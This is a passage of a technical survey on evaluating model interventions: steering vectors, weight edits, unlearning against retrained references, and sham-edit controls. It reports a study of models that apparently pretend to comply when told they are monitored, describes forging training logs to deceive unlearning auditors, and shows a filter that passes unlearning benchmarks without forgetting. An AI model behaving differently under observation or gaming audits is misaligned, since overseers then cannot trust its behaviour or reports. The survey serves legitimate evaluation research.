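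The best predictors were geometric. Braun measured directional agreement, which is the cosine between each question's difference and v, averaged over the questions. In the example above, it is 1 for behaviour A and 0.6 for B. When all the differences have the same length, directional agreement equals ‖v‖ divided by that length, so Braun's ratios of two and four correspond to agreement of roughly 0.5 and 0.25. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals, and their two groups of activations tended to overlap less along v. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one layer, but agreement is a useful check because anyone with the prompts and the source model can compute it before running any steered tests.

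The vector alone isn't enough for this check, because many sets of differences have the same average. The prompts also matter because their format can change the vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors built from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and the answer letter at the end. For the same behaviour, the cosine between two such vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types had a positive average effect and none clearly outperformed the rest, but vectors with similar average effects often helped on different questions. Across individual questions, the effects of vectors built from five worked examples were negatively correlated with those of many of the other types.

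A published average doesn't show how a steering vector affects individual questions. If a vector widens the gap by 2 on 70 questions and narrows it by 1 on the other 30, the average gain is 1.1, the same as for a vector that widens every gap by 1.1. To tell the two vectors apart, readers need each question's result with and without steering.

### When the model and layer change

Nguyen and colleagues wanted models to be more open about what influences their answers. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option, and steered the model towards mentioning the hint in its reasoning. With Gemma 3 4B the effect was close to zero on all three tests, and with Qwen3.5 9B it was small and inconsistent. Gemma 3 12B responded, but by very different amounts. Here are its results for the professor hint at α = 5:

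| Test | Layer | Started mentioning the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 29% | 3% | +26 points |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 3 | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 22% | 16% | +6 points |

On GPQA, steering changed whether the model mentioned the hint in 38% of responses, but raised the overall rate of mentions by only 6 points. With another hint, a snippet of grading code, 15% of responses started mentioning it and 15% stopped. The model always chose its most likely next token in these runs, so random sampling did not cause the changes. But a small disturbance early in a long answer can change everything after it, so a comparison with random directions is needed to show how many of these changes any intervention of the same size would cause.

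Because each test has its own layer, the table also can't show whether differences in the results come from the test or the layer, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. For each test, they chose the layer where a simple classifier could best predict from the activations whether the model would mention the hint. They made that choice using the test questions, and across the GPQA hints the classifier's accuracy was unrelated to how well steering worked. Running every test at every candidate layer would separate the effect of the test from that of the layer.

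Steering also increased the share of looping or incoherent responses by 2 to 3 points on average. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only questions whose unsteered response was coherent, so the share could hardly fall.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that very different vectors can have similar effects. On GPQA, vectors trained by optimisation were nearly at right angles to those computed from averages (the absolute cosine was at most 0.04), yet their effects were comparable. A rebuilt vector that gets the published score may therefore still differ from the original, and comparing the two directly would show whether it does.

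### What a settings search can do to a result

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, function vectors, averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the result should make the model do the task without examples. With the original default settings, the method reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in its prompt in 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over strengths and numbers of heads, it did so in 52%.

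Da Silva and colleagues searched eight steering strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, which makes 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. They reported the best result on 50 test items, and they describe this way of counting as optimistic. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, so a setting that works for one model is a poor guide to what will work for another.

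They also found that a scoring error accounted for part of the published gains of DoLa, which steers by contrasting the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.64 under the original calculation, but only to 0.52 with correctly normalised probabilities. The release should therefore include the scoring code as well.

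Choosing the steering strength on one set of questions and testing it on another can limit the benefit of searching for the best strength. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer they tested. They chose the strength on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, while sparse autoencoders did worse than vectors computed from averages.

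Jørgensen and Hansen showed how much the last result depended on the choice of features and strengths. They matched features to concepts using labelled forum posts and picked a separate strength for each feature, again testing the strengths on held-out instructions. Sparse autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard way of training adapters, though prompting still did better. But their method kept at most the 50 best matches and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, whereas AxBench used a sample of concepts chosen without that filter. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better matching and how much from dropping difficult cases. A list of the rejected features would help answer that.

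### One vector, four strengths, four tasks

Changing a steering vector's strength, α, can change which behaviour it produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer for separate tasks on their own but for an unrelated third task when added together.

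Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such vectors exist but not how common they are. Vectors computed by averaging activations might behave more simply, but Hewitt argues that they are no more natural, and that anyone who relies on a distinction between natural and artificial vectors should define it. Even if averaged vectors do behave more simply, an outsider who receives only a list of numbers can't tell which method produced them.

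A result at one strength is therefore weak evidence about the effect at any other. Tan and colleagues summarised each vector by fitting a straight line to its effect at seven strengths, which would be badly misleading for Hewitt's vector. A straight line would also fit Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU result poorly, because the gain was 28, 26 and 28 points at α = 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Tripling the strength made almost no difference, and without results at lower strengths we can't tell where the effect begins. A published sweep should start at zero, continue until the text becomes incoherent, and report results for each layer and each question.

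### Interventions as shareable files

Software can store much of this in a standard form. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python library that represents an intervention as a configuration listing the layer, the component (such as the MLP output) and the type of operation. Users can save the configuration and share it on Hugging Face. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, which instead turns a user's code into an intervention graph, a record of which internal values to read, what to calculate from them and where to write the results. Users can store the graph, track its versions or send it to a remote server that already has the model loaded.

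Either format is much better than a sentence in a methods section, but neither guarantees a complete record. In pyvene's introductory example, the configuration contains the layer, component and type, while the token position and the new values come from a separate command when the model runs. The configuration can include a constant, but only if the publisher adds it. The NNsight example includes the position, the three affected neurons and their new value, but it loads Llama 3.1 8B by repository name with no revision, so the graph may later run on different files.

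Positions are easy to misread even when the file includes them. The pyvene paper describes position 3 as the third token in one example and as the fourth in another. In the NNsight example, position −1 means the last token, which may be padding if the software has lengthened short prompts to match longer ones. A record is safer if it includes the counting rule and one fully tokenised prompt with the steered tokens marked.

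A shared intervention also normally leaves out the prompts used to produce the vector, the settings the experimenter tried and rejected, and the software versions, so the publisher has to add them separately. Da Silva and colleagues could not replicate one method on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because Hugging Face's software had changed how it handled tokens and stored intermediate results.

### Folding the vector into the weights

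Some publishers may prefer to release an ordinary model that needs no special code. If a layer's MLP ends by computing Wg + b, where g contains the numbers inside the MLP and b is a fixed vector called a bias, then adding αv to the output is the same as changing the bias:

(Wg + b) + αv = Wg + (b + αv)

The steered model is then an edited model with one changed array, and the audit in the previous section applies to it. The Qwen edit stored its direction in W instead, so the steering it applied varied with the input.

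Folding the vector into a bias is exact, apart from rounding, only when the vector is added at every token position. Nguyen and colleagues steered only generated tokens, whereas a changed bias would also affect how the model processes the prompt. Many models, including Llama 2, have no bias at this point, so the publisher would have to add one and change the configuration to match. Software that isn't written to load the extra array may ignore it and run the source model unchanged. Gemma 2 applies its rescaling after the bias, so the simple formula doesn't work.

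| | Vector with code | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size for Llama 2 7B | 4,096 numbers, or 16 KB in 32-bit format | About 14 GB for the full model |
| Token positions | Any | All |
| Trying another strength | Change α | Subtract the old bias, then rescale the difference |
| The control | The same code and files with α = 0 | The source model, loaded separately |
| Likely mistake | Wrong layer, position or scaling | Software ignores the added bias |

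The steering vector is usually a better release for an experimental control than weights with the vector folded in. Both arms of the experiment can load the same weight files, so undeclared weight differences can't affect the comparison. Folded weights are convenient for people whose software can't change a model's activations as it runs. A publisher who offers both should check that they give the same results.

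The publisher can help others catch likely mistakes by including a few test prompts, with the model's scores for the next token before and after steering. If an outsider's scores match both sets, apart from rounding, they have very probably put the right vector in the right place at the right strength. If only the unsteered scores match, the mistake is in the intervention rather than in the model files or the prompt format.

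## Unlearned models: the data removed and the retrained reference

An experimenter can judge a weight edit or a steering vector by comparing the changed model with the original. Unlearning in the strict sense also requires a comparison with a model trained without the removed data, because the original can only show how much the model changed, not whether it changed by the right amount.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) could make both comparisons in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tried several unlearning methods on a model fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and they also had a model fine-tuned without the unwanted articles. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely each model's answers match the correct ones.

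| Model | Questions about unwanted articles | Questions about kept articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the unwanted articles | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept articles | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| NPO plus training on kept articles | 46.1 | 38.6 |

Gradient ascent trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, and NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats that text as examples of bad answers. A model that never saw the unwanted articles scores 33.1 on them, presumably because some answers are guessable and partly correct ones earn credit. NPO's score of 46.1 is closer to that than gradient ascent's 0. A comparison with the original model would instead rank gradient ascent first, because it lowered the score the most. Gradient ascent also scored 0 on the kept articles, which shows that it ruined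 the model.

### The target

As before, F is the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set, which is all that the retrained reference learns from. For a prompt x, let pᵤ(y|x) be the probability that the unlearned model gives response y, and pᵣ(y|x) the probability that the reference does. A common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(x) = Σ_y pᵤ(y|x) ln( pᵤ(y|x) / pᵣ(y|x) )

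The divergence between the unlearned model and the retrained reference is zero when they respond identically and grows as their responses differ. Unlearning succeeds to within a tolerance ε if the average divergence over a stated set of prompts is at most ε. Divergence is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

An unlearned model can miss this target by making the forgotten answer too unlikely. Suppose a model that never read about an author would guess ten birthplaces with equal probability. If the unlearned model guesses only the nine wrong ones, anyone who notices the missing birthplace can work out the answer.

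### Why the final weights are not proof

It might seem enough to check that training on the retain set could have produced the final weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why this fails. Models usually learn from small batches of examples, and one training step changes the weights w to

w − η(g₁ + … + g_b)/b

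where b is the number of examples in the batch, η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of example i, which describes how that example would change the weights. Only the average gradient matters. If a batch with an unwanted record has gradients 1 and 5, and a batch without it has gradients 2 and 4, both average 3 and lead to the same weights. If such substitutes exist at every step that used the record, the same final model can result from training with it or without it. The simplest case is a duplicate, where the owner must remove one of two identical records.

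Thudi and colleagues also show that large batches make near-substitutes easier to find. If individual gradients have total variance σ², the chance that the average over a batch of b examples lies more than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²), so the averages of large batches tend to be similar. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, substitute batches of 1,000 examples led to weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the originals.

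Under this argument, the weights can't prove that F was removed, but testing the model can still provide evidence. If a model recites something that only F contained, the removal failed. If it doesn't, the removal may have worked or the test may have been too weak.

Thudi and colleagues argue that a model's owner could fake a training log offered as evidence of unlearning. An auditor who recomputes a training step has to tolerate small numerical differences, so the owner could replace a batch containing the removed data with another whose result falls within that tolerance. The paper concludes that unlearning is a claim about a procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit it.

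How serious this is depends on how much error an auditor must tolerate. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of known forging methods with those of honest recomputation, on networks of up to 5.7 million weights. When every example in a batch was a substitute, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bf16. When only one example in a large batch was replaced, the error was sometimes close to that of honest recomputation. With deterministic settings and the same type of graphics processor, honest recomputation gave no error, so an auditor with that hardware can insist on an exact match. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows theoretically that random sampling is extremely unlikely to find a substitute unless someone has engineered the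 data.

Developers who claim unlearning should therefore release the training record as well as the weights. The record must contain a checkpoint from before F entered training, the ordered contents of every batch, the random seeds and learning rates, the code, and the hardware and software versions. Outsiders can then rerun a sample of steps, but they still have to trust that the starting checkpoint was never trained on F. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes going further with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs.

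### Replaying the run

A publisher with a complete record can build the reference by rerunning the training. *Unlearning at Scale* reruns it from the last checkpoint before F first appears. X points out that "the model trained without F" doesn't identify a single model, because there are several ways to rerun training on the same retained records. The trainer can keep every batch in place and give the removed examples zero weight, drop them so that some batches shrink, or repack the remaining examples into full batches.

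X tried all three on Pythia 160M, a model with about 160 million weights. The last two columns give the distance between the resulting weights and those of the zero-weight version.

| Removed records | Share of training rerun | Smaller batches | Repacked batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in training | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 41% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
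| 1,013, at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The distances show only that the versions are different models, not which is best. A claim of exact unlearning has to name the version it matches. Small training rules also matter. X adds up the examples' losses instead of averaging them, because removing one example from an averaged batch of four would raise the weight of each remaining example from a quarter to a third. If every example behind an update has been removed, X skips the update, since the optimizer's running averages could otherwise still change the model's weights.

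The zero-weight replay matched a separately run reference bit for bit in all four cases. It also matched for Pythia 2.8B with 5% of the records removed, and for Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of the 4,000 TOFU examples removed. The replay and the reference share most of their code, so a bug in that code could affect both without causing a mismatch. All the runs used a single graphics processor, and the method works only if the trainer starts recording before training begins.

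Replay also rarely saves much computing. If m unwanted records are placed at random among T training positions, the first falls on average at position (T + 1)/(m + 1), and training has to be rerun from there. On average, the rerun covers about m/(m + 1) of the original run, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. On Pythia 2.8B, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183.

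### Benchmarks that a filter can pass

Most groups have neither a replayable record nor a retrained reference. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models, which leaves researchers relying on benchmarks. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of questions about the material to forget and the material to keep.

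A method can do well on such a benchmark by telling the forget and retain sets apart. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses to answer whenever a TOFU question or answer names an author from the forget set. It refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and left every retain question correctly answered, although the model behind it had unlearned nothing.

They then put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a kept author. The retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the kept one. A model trained to refuse rejected the whole prompt, while a method that sorts prompts with a classifier let through correct answers to both questions. Both methods had looked successful when the questions were asked separately.

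Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about ordinary subjects and replaced one wrong option with the name of a virus that appears often in the text used for unlearning. The right answer was still there, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, the standard method for the WMDP benchmark, fell by 28%. The original model's accuracy generally rose on the same altered questions, so they had not become harder. The original model is the right control here because the claim is about damage from unlearning, not about forgetting.

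### Knowledge that comes back

Zhang and colleagues compressed unlearned models to four bits per weight, as people often do to save memory. They report that models unlearned with methods designed to protect other abilities retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards. This is probably because these methods change the weights so little that the original and unlearned values often round to the same four-bit level. Compressing to eight bits, where the levels are 16 times finer, brought back little of the knowledge.

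Both percentages seem to treat a score of zero as complete forgetting, which the retrained model doesn't reach either. A better measure is the share of F's influence that remains:

(unlearned − reference) / (before unlearning − reference)

For gradient ascent plus training on kept articles, Zhang and colleagues' scores on the unwanted news articles give:

| | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
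| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Unlearned | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Share of influence remaining | −14% | 77% |

This result is convincing because compression added 21.2 points to the unlearned model but only 2.9 to the reference model, which never saw the articles. Compression must therefore have exposed knowledge that was still in the unlearned model's weights.

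Other recovery tests, which train the unlearned model a little further or search for a prompt that brings the answers back, are harder to interpret. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which brief training on retained material raised a model's WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Evaluators usually conclude that the knowledge was only hidden, but Feng and colleagues ask whether such tests might instead teach the model the answers.

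Researchers trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly, although its training data could not have included those answers. The benchmark must contain patterns that carry over from one question to another, so a model can improve on the forget set without recovering any forgotten information.

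Feng and colleagues make a weaker case against prompt searches. They calculate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers an earlier test had recovered. But that is only a prompt's capacity, and the earlier researchers had optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues also found a prompt that raised an ordinary model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They had optimised it on a copy of the model deliberately overtrained on the test answers, so information could have leaked through that copy. This shows that a prompt can raise scores without reversing any unlearning, but not that this happened in the earlier work.

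The remedy in both cases is to run the recovery test on the retrained reference as well. If the reference gains as much as the unlearned model, the test is adding the knowledge rather than recovering it. The question format should also match the claim. One prompt found by search restored nearly all of a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but very little when the model had to write the answer.

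### Different code and mismatched references

Results from different papers are often hard to compare because the groups used different evaluation code and settings. OpenUnlearning (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines many methods, metrics and benchmarks in one framework. But *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that performance varied significantly between checkpoints even with the same settings, so readers need the exact weights that produced a score as well as shared code.

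Shared code can't supply a matched reference either. X ran OpenUnlearning's TOFU evaluation on the Llama model with 400 examples exactly removed. The evaluation's "forget quality" is the p-value from a test of whether the model's scores on forget questions and those of a retrained reference could come from the same distribution, so a high value counts as success. X had only the official reference, which was not matched to its model. The exactly unlearned model got about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would look like a complete failure, but the model from before the removal was about as far from the official reference.

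The underlying statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative score distributions. It was 0.210 between the unlearned model and the official reference, but only 0.015 between X's models before and after removal. The smaller gap may mean that Llama had barely learned the 400 examples, since X trained it with a very low learning rate. This can't be confirmed because the scores from before that training are missing. An unlearning release should include evidence that the model had learned the material before removal.

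The gap is a better number to publish than the p-value, because the p-value also depends heavily on the number of questions. With 400 scores per model, a gap of 0.21 is overwhelming evidence of a difference. With 40, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 and would count as a pass.

### Invented facts with a matched reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made retraining practical by using small models and very little data. They taught nine open models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, four invented facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. The reference models went through the same training sequence without the four facts to forget. Restoring the original checkpoint would not pass as successful unlearning, because it would also erase the facts to keep. With five random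 seeds per model, the experiment produced 45 settings and 820 unlearned candidates.

They also measured how much the reference varies between retrainings. In one setting for each of five model families, they retrained it three times and compared the scores for each fact. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families. Two correct retrainings can therefore assign a fact probabilities that differ by a factor of two or more, and an unlearned model can't reasonably be expected to match the reference more closely than that.

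The usual comparison with a reference proved too lenient because it uses the same phrasings as training and unlearning. When Yang and Yeung paraphrased the facts, the candidates that had passed this comparison still favoured the forgotten answers by an average of 2.82 nats over the never-learned level, a factor of about 17. A release should therefore include test phrasings that were not used in training or unlearning.

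They then asked how much someone can certify without a reference. Their test compares the forget facts with similar invented facts that no model has been trained on. An unlearned model should assign both kinds equal probability, relative to the original checkpoint. The test rejects a candidate that assigns the forget facts significantly higher probability.

The number of facts limits what such a test can detect. With m forget facts and n unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. For four of each, that is 1/70, or 0.014. Checking 20 candidates at an overall 5% level requires at least one p-value of 0.0025 or lower, so the test could not reject any candidate, even one that had forgotten nothing. With 16 unseen facts, the minimum falls to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Adding unseen facts requires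 no extra training.

Yang and Yeung checked the test on models whose status they knew. It rejected the model before unlearning in all 45 settings and accepted the retrained reference in 44. Passing was much weaker evidence than failing, since only 28% of the candidates that passed were within retraining noise of the never-learned level. They also built a model that kept all its knowledge but gave lower scores to the answers it was meant to forget. In 12 of the 45 settings, this model passed every test based on outputs.

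The retrained reference itself failed stricter certificates. One used fixed limits for damage to the kept facts and for how well a model returned to its earlier state after relearning the forget facts. The reference met all the requirements in 1 of 45 settings. The model before unlearning exceeded the damage limit in 41 of them, although nothing had damaged it. Researchers who propose a pass mark for unlearning should first test it on a retrained model.

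When Yang and Yeung reset the limits around the reference's own scores and noise, 38 candidates passed, 29 of them from the Qwen family. Qwen's retrained models varied the most, which gave its candidates the widest tolerance. Only four candidates passed when the narrowest family's tolerance was applied to all of them. A noisy reference can make unlearning look better than it is, so a release should report the noise with the result.

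TOFU is a case where only a retrained reference can show how much of F can be inferred from the retain set. A model that never saw the forgotten authors still has fairly low surprisal on answers about them, at 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on new questions. The facts can partly be guessed from the style of the other authors' entries, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that training on some TOFU questions helps with others. The test without a reference requires forgotten facts to be as surprising as new ones, so it rejected every candidate.

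### When full retraining is too expensive

The substitute for retraining the full model that takes the least compute is to apply the same unlearning procedure to a small model and compare the result with a small model retrained without the removed data. This can expose a bad procedure early, and the publisher can repeat the retraining several times to measure the noise. It is weaker evidence about a large model, which may store the same material differently, so the publisher should present it as a test of the method, not of the released weights.

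Injecting invented facts and then removing them works for a model of any size that the publisher can afford to fine-tune. The original model has certainly never seen the facts, and the publisher has to repeat only the fine-tuning to make the reference. But such facts are unlike most real knowledge. Yang and Yeung's models learned each one from three phrasings within 250 training steps, whereas a model may see a real fact in thousands of documents and connect it to many others. A method's success with injected facts doesn't show that it can remove knowledge of that kind.

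Fine-tuning a model on real text and then removing that text gives a less clean comparison. The second dataset in Zhang and colleagues' study uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and fan-written articles about them as the retain set. The reference model is fine-tuned only on the articles, but these retell much of the plot, and its base model may already have been trained on the novels. It is therefore a fair reference for removing the fine-tuning data, but not for removing knowledge of Harry Potter.

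For knowledge acquired throughout training, the best public substitute for a retrained reference is a pair of models trained from the start, one with the relevant data and one without it. The Deep Ignorance suite provides such unfiltered and filtered models for hazardous biology. An experimenter can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered model, which shows roughly where unlearning should end. People who can't see the forget set can also make this comparison, because they need only the models.

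The filter determines what the retrained reference represents. Relevant documents that the filter misses stay in both models' training data, so the reference may contain more of the targeted knowledge than a model trained without any of them. Harmless documents removed by mistake make the reference worse at neighbouring subjects, and an unlearning method shouldn't have to reproduce that loss. Filtering also leaves less text to train on. The trainer can accept a shorter run, repeat documents or add new ones, but each choice introduces another difference between the two models.

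The suite also cannot serve as a reference for a different model. A group that unlearns hazardous biology from a Qwen model can use the suite to test its method, but the Qwen model would need its own counterpart trained on filtered data. Without one, the group can report that the model now answers fewer questions correctly and how well that result survives recovery tests, but it cannot directly measure how close the model is to one that never saw the data.

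## Sham edits, repeated edits and other comparison models

A retrained reference is the target for an unlearned model. Most other edits have no such target, so experimenters compare the edited model with its pre-edit checkpoint. This comparison measures the effect of the whole edit. They also need sham edits to measure how much of that effect comes from the part thought to cause it, such as a loop direction or a set of correct answers.

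Sometimes a sham edit produces most of the effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Only the remaining 7.7 points can be credited to rewarding correct answers.

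Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a step in the algorithm that limits each update, which can strengthen habits the model already had. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes it to memorised test questions. On LiveMathBench, where its tests found no such memorisation, accuracy rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on Qwen but found little or no benefit for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also says the Qwen model's starting score was probably too low because of a mismatch between training and testing. The difference between Qwen and Llama is a good reason to run the sham edit on the same model as the real one.

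### Which sham for which rival

| Sham | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Run the editing code but change nothing | Converting or saving the model changed the score |
| Random direction of equal norm in the same layers | Any disturbance of that size in that place would do the same |
| Same method applied to randomly chosen weights | The choice of weights was irrelevant |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data for the same number of steps | Any further training would do the same |
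| Same procedure with shuffled labels | The texts or the procedure produce the effect whatever the labels |

Syed's training of randomly placed weights in the Qwen model is a sham of the third kind, and it raised the mathematics score considerably.

Neutral data should resemble the real training data in length and format. Otherwise the real edit may teach the model something incidental that the sham doesn't, such as giving shorter answers, and the experimenter will attribute that effect to the ingredient. Training for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee an equal change, because text the model already predicts well changes the weights very little. The publisher should therefore report the norm of the weight difference for each edit.

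Shuffling has to destroy the signal completely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, because the rewards were right more often than wrong. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. When 50% were reversed, it learned nothing. That differs from the result with random rewards above, but the two experiments used different models and training algorithms.

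A small set of examples also limits the number of shuffles. Astra computed the Qwen edit's loop direction, u, from four pairs of texts. The labels in each pair can be swapped or left alone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 labelings. Reversing all four pairs in any labeling turns u into −u, which leaves the edit formula unchanged, so there are eight different edits, the real one and seven shams. For each sham, the experimenter should also choose the columns and strength again, since Astra used u to choose both.

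### Matching the size

A sham edit needs the same rank as the real edit, as well as the same norm. A rank-one edit concentrates its change in one direction, while independent noise in every weight spreads the change across all directions. For a 1,024 by 3,584 matrix, noise of the same norm can push the output at most about a twentieth as far as a rank-one edit can.

The Qwen edit allows a closer match. Its change to a layer is uvᵀ, where v determines how strongly the edit acts at each token and u sets the direction. Replacing u with a random vector r of length 1 gives rvᵀ, which has the same norm and rank as the real edit and changes the same columns. If the activations entering the layer are the same, it also acts on the same tokens with the same strength. This control is stricter than the random direction in Astra's search, which probably made a smaller change.

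In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) matched their sham edits to the real edit on several measures. The real edit removed the largest 1% of the rank-one pieces from the matrices that determine how much each token attends to the others, in nine layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 25.1 points, compared with 2.6 points after matched random edits. In another control, they scaled a random change until it altered the size of the activations and the variance of the attention scores about as much as the real edit did, with a typical mismatch of 1.8% on one measure and 2.6% on the other. The model kept most of its reasoning ability after this random change.

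A sham edit can be matched too closely to the real one. If the real edit works by changing the attention scores, a sham matched on those scores may reproduce part of the mechanism, and subtracting the sham's effect will then make the real edit look weaker than it is.

### Random directions in steering

A random vector is often a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/64, so it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane. When two random directions defined the plane, the rotation had little or no effect on five of the six models tested.

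Random vectors are not always harmless, especially at high strengths. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports that a random vector with the same length as an "anger minus calm" vector made no visible difference to GPT-2 XL's completions at strength 1, but shifted them noticeably at strength 10. Another sham, a vector computed from a meaningless string of letters, disrupted the text even when scaled to roughly the random vector's length at strength 1.

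Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in a random direction could raise the rate of unsafe responses from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. A rise from 0% to 10% after a deliberate edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit's content caused the rise.

Vectors of equal length have unequal effects partly because models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) estimates that the most sensitive directions contribute only 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. Removing them barely changed the vector (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974) but typically reduced a measure of the model's sensitivity by three quarters.

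A more demanding sham edit is derived from real examples that lack the feature the original edit is supposed to target. *PRISM* (2026) tests the claim that some models pretend to comply when a prompt tells them they are being monitored. A direction computed from compliant answers with and without monitoring raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance by 7.4 points per unit of strength. The sham direction came from the same comparison among refusals, where the model can't be pretending to comply, and it raised compliance by 11.3 points. Both directions probably carry information about which prompt the model has read. A random vector might well have had no effect, and the test would then not have cast doubt on the original claim.

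### Ten shams and a threshold

Suppose an edit raises a score by 6.0 points, and ten matched shams change it by

0.5, −1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 0.0, 3.0, 1.0, −0.5, 2.5 and 1.0

The mean sham effect is 1.0. If E is the real edit's effect and S̄ the mean sham effect, the part attributable to the ingredient is

A = E − S̄ = 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 points

E and S̄ are both differences from the same pre-edit checkpoint, so the checkpoint's score cancels out of A. This leaves the edited model's score minus the sham models' average score, so an error in measuring the checkpoint can't affect A.

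The spread of the shams shows how large E must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Their standard deviation s is 1.29. If the real edit were just another sham, its effect would have only a 2.5% chance of exceeding

S̄ + t·s·√(1 + 1/n) = 1.0 + 2.26 × 1.29 × 1.05 ≈ 4.1 points

Here n is the number of shams, and t is the standard multiplier for ten values, assuming the sham effects are roughly normally distributed. The real edit's gain of 6.0 points is well above this threshold. A gain of 3.5 points would be below it, even though the usual comparison would show a clear improvement.

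The real edit has to be distinguishable from individual shams, so the threshold uses s·√(1 + 1/n). The formula s/√n describes the uncertainty in the shams' average and would give a threshold of 1.9, which three of the ten shams exceed.

A rank test avoids the assumption about the distribution but needs more shams. If the real edit beats all ten shams, the p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 shams. Shihab and colleagues used five random versions, so their smallest possible p-value is 1/6. They rely instead on the size of the gap, 25.1 points against 2.6, and on finding the same order in all 20 combinations of model and test.

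### One edited model is a sample of one

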